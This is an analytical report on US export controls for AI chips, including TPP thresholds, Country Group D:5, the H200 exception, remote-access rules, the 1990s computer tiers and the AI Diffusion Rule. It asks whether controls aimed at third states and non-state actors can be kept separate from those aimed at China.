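# Whether AI chip controls can target third states and non-state actors without targeting China

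## What do AI chip controls and cloud customer checks do, and whom do they reach?

The United States restricts foreign sales of AI chips, the processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models in a data centre. A company needs a government permit, called an export licence, to ship these chips to certain countries or to certain customers in any country. Since November 2026 the rules also cover some companies that keep the chips abroad and rent out the chips' computing power. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and has aimed them chiefly at China.

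The same tools might serve a second purpose, keeping dangerous AI from hostile third states (any state other than the United States and China) and from non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal organisations and individuals who act without a state's authority. Washington and Beijing both say they want that. Can rules for the second purpose be kept separate from rules for the first, in law, in enforcement and in cloud services? And would Beijing join a supplier regime, in which the states that make a sensitive item agree on whom they will not sell it to, while Washington goes on using the same tools against China?

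### Why chips

Chips are easier for a government to count and to stop at a border than the other inputs to an advanced AI model. Few firms can make them. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, note that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the latest extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for cutting-edge AI chips. American firms are strong in chip design, and firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold other stages of production. A government that can restrict what a handful of these companies sell can therefore limit the world's supply of chips.

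A chip is also a physical object, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. BIS tried to control the files of certain closed models in January 2025. It dropped that control in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law bulletin on the January 2025 rule, refers to the "large clusters" of chips necessary to train the most advanced models. Anyone training one has to place a large order or many small ones, and either leaves evidence. This argument is about training, since running a model that someone else has already trained can take far fewer chips.

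The control still has gaps. Allen and Goldston write that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model of 2024 on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the first controls took effect. They also cite an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders seventy times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

### How an export licence works

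BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, with specific entries for AI chips and the servers that contain them. An exporter checks the entry for its product to see which destinations require a licence. It must then check the buyer and the intended use, because either can create a licence requirement even where the destination does not.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which decides under a policy it has announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the licence is close to a formality. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application individually, and under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal. In the rule that set the present pattern, BIS (2023) chose a presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for most buyers elsewhere.

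American jurisdiction continues after the first sale. A licence may also be needed to re-export a chip from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within the same country. These rules aim to prevent diversion, in which a legally exported item reaches a user or country that was not allowed to receive it.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. A chip made in one foreign country and sold in another may therefore need the US government's permission, even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition makes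 effectively every chip on earth American in origin. To enforce the controls, BIS still has to find out where the chips have gone.

### Total processing performance

A rule that singles out powerful chips needs a number. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP): a chip's peak rate of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The formal definition in BIS's 2023 rule is

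TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) that the chip can do in a second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. With a data-sheet figure, the 2 is already in it.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is

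989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The main control threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold. Multiplying by bit length prevents designers from avoiding the rule by changing number formats. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest one counts. The score excludes any extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros in the data.

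A smaller chip can still need a licence if its performance is high enough relative to its area. BIS calculates performance density by dividing a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres, and the stricter control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without such a test, a manufacturer could offer the same computing power as a bundle of smaller chips, each under the main threshold.

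The November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s by the arithmetic above. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Picking the target

A rule can choose its target by destination, by the identity of the user or by the end use. American law does all three.

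The simplest controls are based on destination. Under BIS's 2023 rule, an AI chip needs a licence if it is going to a country that the US considers a concern for national security or missile technology, or that is under a US arms embargo. Countries that also belong to certain partner groups are exempt. An exporter can apply most of this rule from the shipping address, but can't tell from the address alone who will use the chip. A control based only on destination therefore treats a dangerous group in a friendly country the same as a hospital there.

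The standard tool for targeting by user is the Entity List, a register of people, companies and institutions, including the Chinese technology company Huawei, that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy interests. Similar rules already cover some non-state actors. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, notes that the Treasury maintains an embargo on designated terrorists, terrorist organisations and drug traffickers, and that BIS has its own controls on such persons. Because these rules apply to named parties, they do not cover a front company until it is listed.

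A headquarters test covers a whole class of companies, so it doesn't depend on naming each one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates the requirement as it stood before November 2026: an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This includes a Frankfurt subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen and a Dubai subsidiary with a parent in Tehran.

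Finally, an end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, whatever its destination. The clearest American example, which predates the chip rules, is a set of three sections of the export regulations cited by Allen and Goldston. These sections require a licence for almost any item that might help to make weapons of mass destruction, including items on no control list. In principle, such a rule treats a Chinese laboratory, a third state and a terrorist cell alike. But it depends on what the exporter knows or ought to suspect, and an exporter can tell little from a general-purpose processor about how it will be used.

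In practice BIS combines the three. In October 2022 it added an end-use control on items for supercomputers, but only for supercomputers in China or on their way there (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS also describes its November 2026 control on data centres as an end-use control, although whether it applies depends on where the company receiving the computing power is headquartered.

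### Country Group D:5

Most of the strictest chip rules refer to Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries in the American table. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's note, lists the members. Corrected to leave out Cambodia, the list has 23 countries: China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Burma and Afghanistan; Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen in the Middle East; Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti in Latin America and the Caribbean; and Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Africa. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. Macau is outside the group, so BIS adds it to the chip rules by name.

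This list is an odd one for AI policy because nobody drew it up with AI in mind. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and BIS copies the result. The list therefore includes China, whose AI companies compete with America's, Iran and North Korea, which are the kind of state the second purpose concerns, and South Sudan and Haiti, which no one fears as AI powers.

In November 2025, for example, the State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list, citing the country's pursuit of peace and security, its renewed defence cooperation with the United States and its work against transnational crime. None of these reasons concerned computing, but the change removed Cambodia from D:5 at once, because the State Department's list prevails where it differs from BIS's table. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) only updated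 the table to match three months later. BIS expected a more permissive review of licences for Cambodia as a result, and about a hundred more applications a year. Cambodia remains in the national-security group, so chips going there can still need a licence.

### Renting instead of buying

Remote access means using a chip's computing power over a network, usually by renting it, without possessing the chip. BIS long held that the export rules did not cover this service, reasoning that the provider ships the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that position. Before that rule, a company that could not lawfully buy H100s could fairly argue that it was lawful to rent them in a third state.

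Rules about who may rent AI chips depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks do the same to keep out money launderers. Under the November 2026 rule, the data centre checks its customers, and the company selling it chips must obtain and keep records of those checks, including whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other firms. If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, that is a red flag the seller must resolve before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

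BIS also uses KYC checks as a condition of individual licences. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China and Macau requires the company receiving the chips to screen its users and prevent unauthorised parties from gaining remote access. A Chinese buyer can therefore end up enforcing US restrictions on access. In both cases, the provider looks mainly for a connection to a forbidden country or a listed party. Even a thorough check may not reveal what an unlisted customer intends to do with the computing power.

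### The controls since 2022

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips, and on items for supercomputers, going to China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds in terms of TPP and extended the chip controls to many more countries.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
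- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

The October 2022 limits did not cover slightly slower chips, which Nvidia went on selling to Chinese customers. BIS came to regard these chips as nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, and the October 2023 thresholds brought them under control. Allen and Goldston report that DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train its R1 model.

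That rule also extended the chip controls well beyond China and Macau, but BIS still presented the revisions as a further restriction on China's ability to modernise its armed forces. BIS also mentioned weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of advanced computing, so the concern behind the second purpose appeared in the text, even though the rule was written about China.

### Supplier regimes

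One country's export controls work only while no other country sells the same thing. An American official conceded after October 2022 that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Supplier regimes address this problem by coordinating controls among countries. Allen and Goldston name four: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated embargoes on the communist states. Each regime's members agree unanimously on a list of goods that should require a licence, and each government then applies the list through its own law.

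The United States imposed its AI chip controls alone, outside all four. It later reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines. The deal targeted China, which took no part in it.

China does, however, belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as does Russia. BIS's table of country groups has a column for that group's members, but a footnote explains that it omits China, Russia and Belarus. The United States thus already belongs to one supplier regime alongside governments that it denies the standing it gives other members.

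## Can a chip rule be written that covers third states but not China?

A chip rule can, on paper, cover third states but not China. The United States already has export rules that apply to Iran or North Korea but not to China, and others that depend on what a buyer does, regardless of its country. In the 1990s it ran a licensing system for powerful computers that put China in one category and the states Washington then called rogue in a stricter one. It is harder to find wording that leaves China out and still covers the buyers who matter.

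### Rules that do not depend on China

The American embargoes on individual countries are older than the chip controls and work independently of them. BIS requires a licence to send North Korea almost anything except food and medicine. The embargoes on Iran and Cuba are nearly as broad, and the Treasury enforces its own sanctions on both. Even if BIS repealed all its AI chip rules, a chip bound for Tehran would still need a licence, which the government would almost certainly refuse.

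Syria used to be in the same position. President Trump revoked most of the sanctions on it in June 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, and that September BIS began allowing exports of ordinary civilian goods to Syria without a licence. This doesn't cover AI chips, because they are on the Commerce Control List, and Syria is still in Country Group D:5. But the chip rules already reflect the change. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China makes applicants disclose any remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, but not Syria. A rule that names its targets has to be rewritten when policy changes, whereas one that refers to D:5 changes automatically, as happened with Cambodia.

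When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS began to require a licence to export anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia, and normally refused applications. It extended the rule to Belarus within days and also claimed jurisdiction over many foreign-made goods bound for Russia. None of this restricted what Chinese companies could buy for their own use. BIS later restricted a number of Chinese companies by putting them on the Entity List for supplying Russia's armed forces. So a rule aimed at a third state can still lead to penalties on Chinese firms that supply that state.

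The end-use rules on weapons of mass destruction and missiles depend on what the exporter knows about the purpose of a sale. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the purpose is a prohibited one, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence.

These rules do not treat all countries alike. The section on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, but part of the missile section applies only to listed countries, including China. Another part exempts the official nuclear-weapon programmes of NATO members that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which covers Britain and France but not China or Russia. A weapons rule meant only for third states would have to exempt all five recognised nuclear powers.

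The export regulations also include controls on designated persons. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), a law-firm note, the sanctions programmes behind one of these controls, section 744.8, cover weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, narcotics and criminal networks, as well as Russia and Belarus. A person whom the Treasury designates under the terrorism programme falls under the section even without a connection to any particular country.

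### The H200 exception

The January 2026 rule went further by treating China more leniently than the rest of D:5. It allows case-by-case review only for buyers located in China or Macau, and only for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

The exception covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set these limits with particular products in mind. AMD's MI325X is just inside both, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, according to AMD's published figures. The H200 is also under the TPP limit, at roughly 15,800, about the same as the H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed the limits.

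An applicant must satisfy a long list of conditions:

- **Supply.** Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would serve them. The chips sent to China and Macau may have at most half the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
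- **Use.** The chips must not be for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody on the Entity List or covered by section 744.8 may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- **Customers.** The buyer must describe its KYC checks, and the applicant must hand over the list of remote users.
- **Models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

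Routing the chips through an American laboratory also lets Washington collect a 25 per cent import tariff on them.

The presumption of denial still applies to every other D:5 country and to some sales to Chinese companies. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment to China from a warehouse in a third state is still likely to be refused. The same is true of sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, so a firm in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shenzhen but not for one in Singapore.

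BIS approved many more chips for sale than were delivered. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House committee figures in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That month, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had delivered none, and that the approved firms had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" and that "very few" chips had been shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

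Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If those chips accounted for the $2.4 billion, they would have sold for about $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so either most of that stock came from outside the quarter's licensed sales or the count is too high.

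This shows that, as a matter of law, China can be treated apart from the rest of its country group. BIS made the change by rewriting one paragraph of its review policy and adding a set of conditions for applications. It needed no new statute, advance notice or public comment, and the rule took effect two days after its release. Iran and North Korea stayed in the same country group as China, under the same licence requirement, and only the way BIS reviews applications differed.

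The trade figures are weak evidence either way, because Beijing was holding chips back while Washington was letting them through. The exception is also poor evidence that Washington has separated its two aims, because the supply conditions exist to keep China behind the United States and would make no sense in a rule against terrorism. Kessler defended the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, find it unclear whether American policy is meant to cap China's AI capability, to slow its growth or only to shape the conditions in which it grows. Ten months later BIS wrote its rule on rented computing power for D:5 as a whole, with no exception for China.

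A rule for the second purpose would copy the conditions on use, but their early record is discouraging. Tang and Tran expected these conditions to be very hard to verify inside China, because buyers can move chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a university with deep ties to China's armed forces bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist.

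### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States had treated China differently from the smaller hostile states once before, and for much longer. In October 1995 President Clinton announced new controls on high-performance computers, which took effect the following January and divided the world into four tiers. The controls measured computing power in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which like TPP took account of the length of the numbers processed as well as the speed.

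| Tier | Countries | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and others | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, South Africa, parts of central Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and other former Soviet states, India, Pakistan, most of the Middle East, including Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
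| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Near-total embargo |

Seven thousand MTOPS is seven billion operations a second. An H100 does more than a hundred thousand times as many, though on shorter numbers.

Under the tiers in force in 1996, a university in Beijing could buy a 5,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, a weapons laboratory in Beijing needed a licence, and a university in Tehran could not realistically buy one at all. A single regulation thus combined limits on a rival's armed forces with a much stricter rule for the smaller states.

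The weak point was that sellers had to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sold four machines without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The company said it had believed the machines were for environmental research. IBM computers reached the other laboratory, Arzamas-16, and in 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and accepted a fine of $8.5 million.

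Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for 1998. From February of that year, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. The Commerce, Defence, State and Energy Departments and the arms control agency had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on each of these machines after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days.

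The Clinton administration soon began raising the limit. For civilian buyers in tier 3, it decided in July 1999 to raise the limit from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300, and in February 2000 to raise it to 20,000. That August it dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers and set a single limit of 28,000. It raised this to 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later the Bush administration raised it to 190,000, which was 27 times the limit set a little over six years earlier.

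This happened because ordinary processors improved so fast that a limit written for supercomputers soon applied to office machines. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the export controls. A buyer could also link several permitted computers to match the performance of a forbidden one. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, made this point in a December 2000 report that called the whole control system ineffective.

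None of this had much effect on tier 4, because a near-total embargo doesn't depend on a performance limit. The law treated China and Iran differently throughout, and the gap was wider by 2002 than in 1996 because China could by then buy most commercial computers without a licence. But the attempt to hold China itself to a fixed level of performance failed.

Thresholds for AI chips may rise in the same way. When BIS set its main threshold of 4,800 TPP in 2023, one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, already exceeded it. The H200 exception has a threshold of 21,000 TPP, more than four times as high. The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese buyer still needs a licence for an H200, whereas the changes around 2000 removed the licence requirement. But a third-state rule with its own performance threshold would have the same problem as tier 3, and an embargo on named states would mostly avoid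 it.

### Three draft rules and four buyers

Imagine that BIS wants a new rule for third states and is considering three drafts.

- The **headquarters draft** requires a licence for any buyer that is located in a D:5 country or Macau, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. This is roughly the present approach.
- The **embargo draft** has the same wording but replaces D:5 and Macau with six named states: Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. These are the places on the January 2026 disclosure list, without China and Macau.
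- The **weapons draft** requires a licence for any buyer in any country if the seller knows that the chips will help to make weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them.

Suppose four customers approach an honest American seller. The first is a cloud company headquartered in Hangzhou, and the second is a state institute in Tehran that says it works on medical imaging. The third is a Malaysian-owned reseller in Kuala Lumpur that doesn't name its customers, and the fourth is a shell company in Dubai whose owners the seller can't identify.

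| Buyer | Headquarters draft | Embargo draft | Weapons draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud company | Licence needed | No licence | No licence, unless the seller knows of weapons work |
| Iranian institute | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence, if the seller has no reason to doubt the stated purpose |
| Malaysian reseller | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Shell company | Depends on the unknown owner | Depends on the unknown owner | No licence, unless the seller knows of weapons work |

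Only the embargo draft treats the Chinese company and the Iranian institute differently. The headquarters draft fails the drafting test because it treats them the same. The weapons draft fails because it lets the institute buy chips based on its own description of its work. In practice, a seller would be suspicious of a state institute in Tehran, and under the wide meaning of "knows" that suspicion might be enough to block the sale. But the outcome would then depend on the buyer's nationality again, through the seller's judgement.

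The weapons draft has one advantage over the others. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but is outside D:5, so the two country-based drafts would not cover a Pakistani weapons laboratory. The weapons draft would require a licence for sales to it, if the seller knew what the laboratory was.

None of the three drafts covers the Malaysian reseller. The two country-based drafts would apply if the seller knew that the chips were going on to Tehran, because Iran would then be the real destination, but the seller can't learn this from a reseller that doesn't disclose its customers. In November 2026 BIS responded by adding a destination rule, which requires a licence for most AI chip sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review notes that buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A rule of that kind covers the reseller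 and every honest Malaysian buyer.

The shell company needs a different remedy. BIS could require a licence by default from any buyer that doesn't prove who owns it. Under the present headquarters test, a Chinese company that hides its ownership may get chips that it would otherwise be refused. If the licence requirement were combined with the embargo draft, that company would do better to disclose its ownership, because being Chinese would no longer count against it. Buyers that still hid their ownership would be more likely to be the ones the rule is meant to stop.

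### The ownership rule that Washington traded away

BIS has written a general rule on ownership, and its history shows that such rules need careful drafting. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own half or more. The rule counts their stakes together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed parties with 30 and 20 per cent, which together reach the threshold. A company that a listed party controls through its board falls outside the test if listed parties own less than half of it.

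The rule dealt with part of the shell-company problem. If a seller knows that a listed party may be among the owners but can't tell how large its stake is, the seller may have to apply for a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). A seller that knows nothing about the owners would not have that warning, so the Dubai company in the example could still buy from it.

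This BIS rule covered both companies owned by firms on the Entity List, many of them Chinese, and companies owned by people whom the Treasury had designated for terrorism, drug trafficking or weapons proliferation. Beijing objected to the first part. In November 2025 Washington suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths. Washington has since extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027.

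The suspension removed both parts. This probably did little damage to counter-terrorism, because the Treasury's older ownership test for the people it sanctions remains in force. But BIS could have issued one ownership rule for the Entity List and another for terrorists, traffickers and proliferators, then given up the first in the trade talks and kept the second. A third-state chip rule would also need to be separate from the controls on China, because if they were in the same paragraph, a bargain over China could lead to its suspension too.

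### What the wording leaves open

For now, the embargo draft would add almost nothing to American law, because all six of its states are already in D:5 and most are also under separate embargoes or sanctions. It would matter if the United States relaxed the D:5 controls for China but wanted to keep Iran and North Korea from benefiting, or if another government adopted the same text. China could enact a rule that names North Korea, if it were willing to, but it could hardly enact one that names Chinese companies as a danger.

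The draft would also give the institute in Tehran a new way to get chips. Once the cloud company in Hangzhou could buy freely, the institute could ask to buy some of its chips or rent time on its machines. American law would still forbid the resale, and a condition on remote users like the one from January 2026 could cover the rental. In both cases, Washington would depend on the Chinese government to let American officials check whether the company had complied.

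## Do US chip rules for third countries serve mainly to keep chips from China?

US chip rules for third countries serve mainly to keep chips from China, although one of the two that reached furthest, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had wider aims. It was the more ambitious of the two and would have limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy. The other, from November 2026, imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and a few other countries that the US doesn't regard as enemies. The list of countries alone doesn't show a rule's purpose, because BIS might restrict sales to Malaysia out of concern about Malaysia itself or about someone there sending the chips on to China.

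One way to tell is to ask whether BIS would still have a reason for each provision if the United States let China buy any chip it wanted.

### Three groups of countries

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send AI chips to any country in the world, then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) has three groups:

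| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Companies from these countries generally need no licence if they certify that they will meet certain conditions |
| Middle group | Every country in neither of the other groups, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia | Small orders need only a notice to BIS, and larger ones need a licence and count towards a national limit |
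| Restricted | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

By default, a middle-group country could receive chips totaling up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. India and Malta had the same limit. BIS could double the limit for a government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

The national limit mattered most to large buyers that BIS had not vetted, because some other sales did not count towards it. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under the exception for small orders. A data-centre company that passed BIS's security review got a separate allowance in each country where it operated. This allowance began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to just over 5 billion TPP, about 320,000 H100s, in 2027.

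BIS estimated how large a chip cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, then set the company allowances to stay about twelve months behind that size. A vetted company in Warsaw or Mumbai could have trained a good model, but not one of the best in the world at the time.

### What BIS wanted to prevent

Only some of BIS's reasons for the Diffusion Rule concerned China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. It also cited assessments by American intelligence and homeland-security officials that AI could help people without expert training develop chemical or biological weapons. BIS wanted to keep advanced models from "malicious state and non-state actors", which is very close to the second purpose. It also cited a statute that makes America's technological lead a matter of national security.

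If China could buy chips freely, BIS would no longer need to worry about Chinese subsidiaries, but it would still need to worry about theft. BIS argued that exporting an advanced model, or the means to produce one, adds to the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. North Korean hackers could steal a model from a badly guarded data centre whether or not the US restricted chip sales to China.

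BIS limited where companies could put their chips in order to keep the training of the most advanced models in a few places it trusted, with the largest share in the United States. These limits also had little to do with smuggling. A company with BIS's worldwide authorisation had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

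The Diffusion Rule had reasons independent of China. BIS worried about what others might take from the middle-group countries, and about losing the American lead. Neither worry implied that these countries were themselves dangerous, and BIS did not accuse Poland or Switzerland, for example, of planning to misuse AI.

The rule also did little about small malicious buyers. BIS allowed small orders on easy terms because it considered 1,700 H100s far too few to train the most advanced models. Its existing bans on certain users and uses still applied to those orders, but a group that had avoided being listed could have bought a substantial cluster.

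### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster also notes that the industry and American partners and allies had protested.

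BIS did not relax its stance on diversion that month. It issued new guidance that, according to the trade-control journal WorldECR (2025), listed eleven kinds of customer behaviour that should make a seller suspicious.

The announcement left some companies unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also suspended the headquarters test, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement dated from November 2023 and still applied. The law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS had stopped enforcing only the destination-based controls, and only for sales that didn't involve a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

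A Malaysian company could therefore buy AI chips for use in Malaysia without a licence, but a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not. Washington had dropped its limits on what third countries could buy for themselves but kept its limits on Chinese companies there. The headquarters test also covers companies from Iran, Russia and the other D:5 countries, but China is the only D:5 country with a large AI industry.

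This is fairly strong evidence about Washington's priorities, but it doesn't show that officials had stopped caring about terrorism. They may have concluded that the drawbacks of a worldwide limit outweighed its value against terrorism. Limiting sales to India or Poland costs American companies revenue and annoys friendly governments, and nearly all the buyers affected are harmless. Limits on sales to China also cost revenue, but Washington has been more willing to accept that loss.

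### Who wrote the November 2026 rule, and what it replaced

BIS issued the rule of November 2026 but apparently did not write it. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing and direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The law firm WilmerHale sees this division of work as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue the rule. The rule's preamble also names the two bodies as drafters, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

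The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the special authorisation for data-centre companies. Morrison Foerster point out that two pieces survived. One is an exception that lets companies outside D:5 receive chips for manufacturing or storage, so a factory can still assemble them into servers. The other is BIS's claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips anywhere in the world, which means it can still impose a licence requirement on any country it chooses.

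The rule's most discussed provisions cover data centres that rent computing power to companies from D:5 countries. It also added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies to local buyers even if they have no Chinese customers.

### The five countries

BIS says it chose these five countries because of the risk of diversion, which it describes as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and later calls unacceptable. It doesn't accuse any of the five governments of wanting dangerous AI for itself. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

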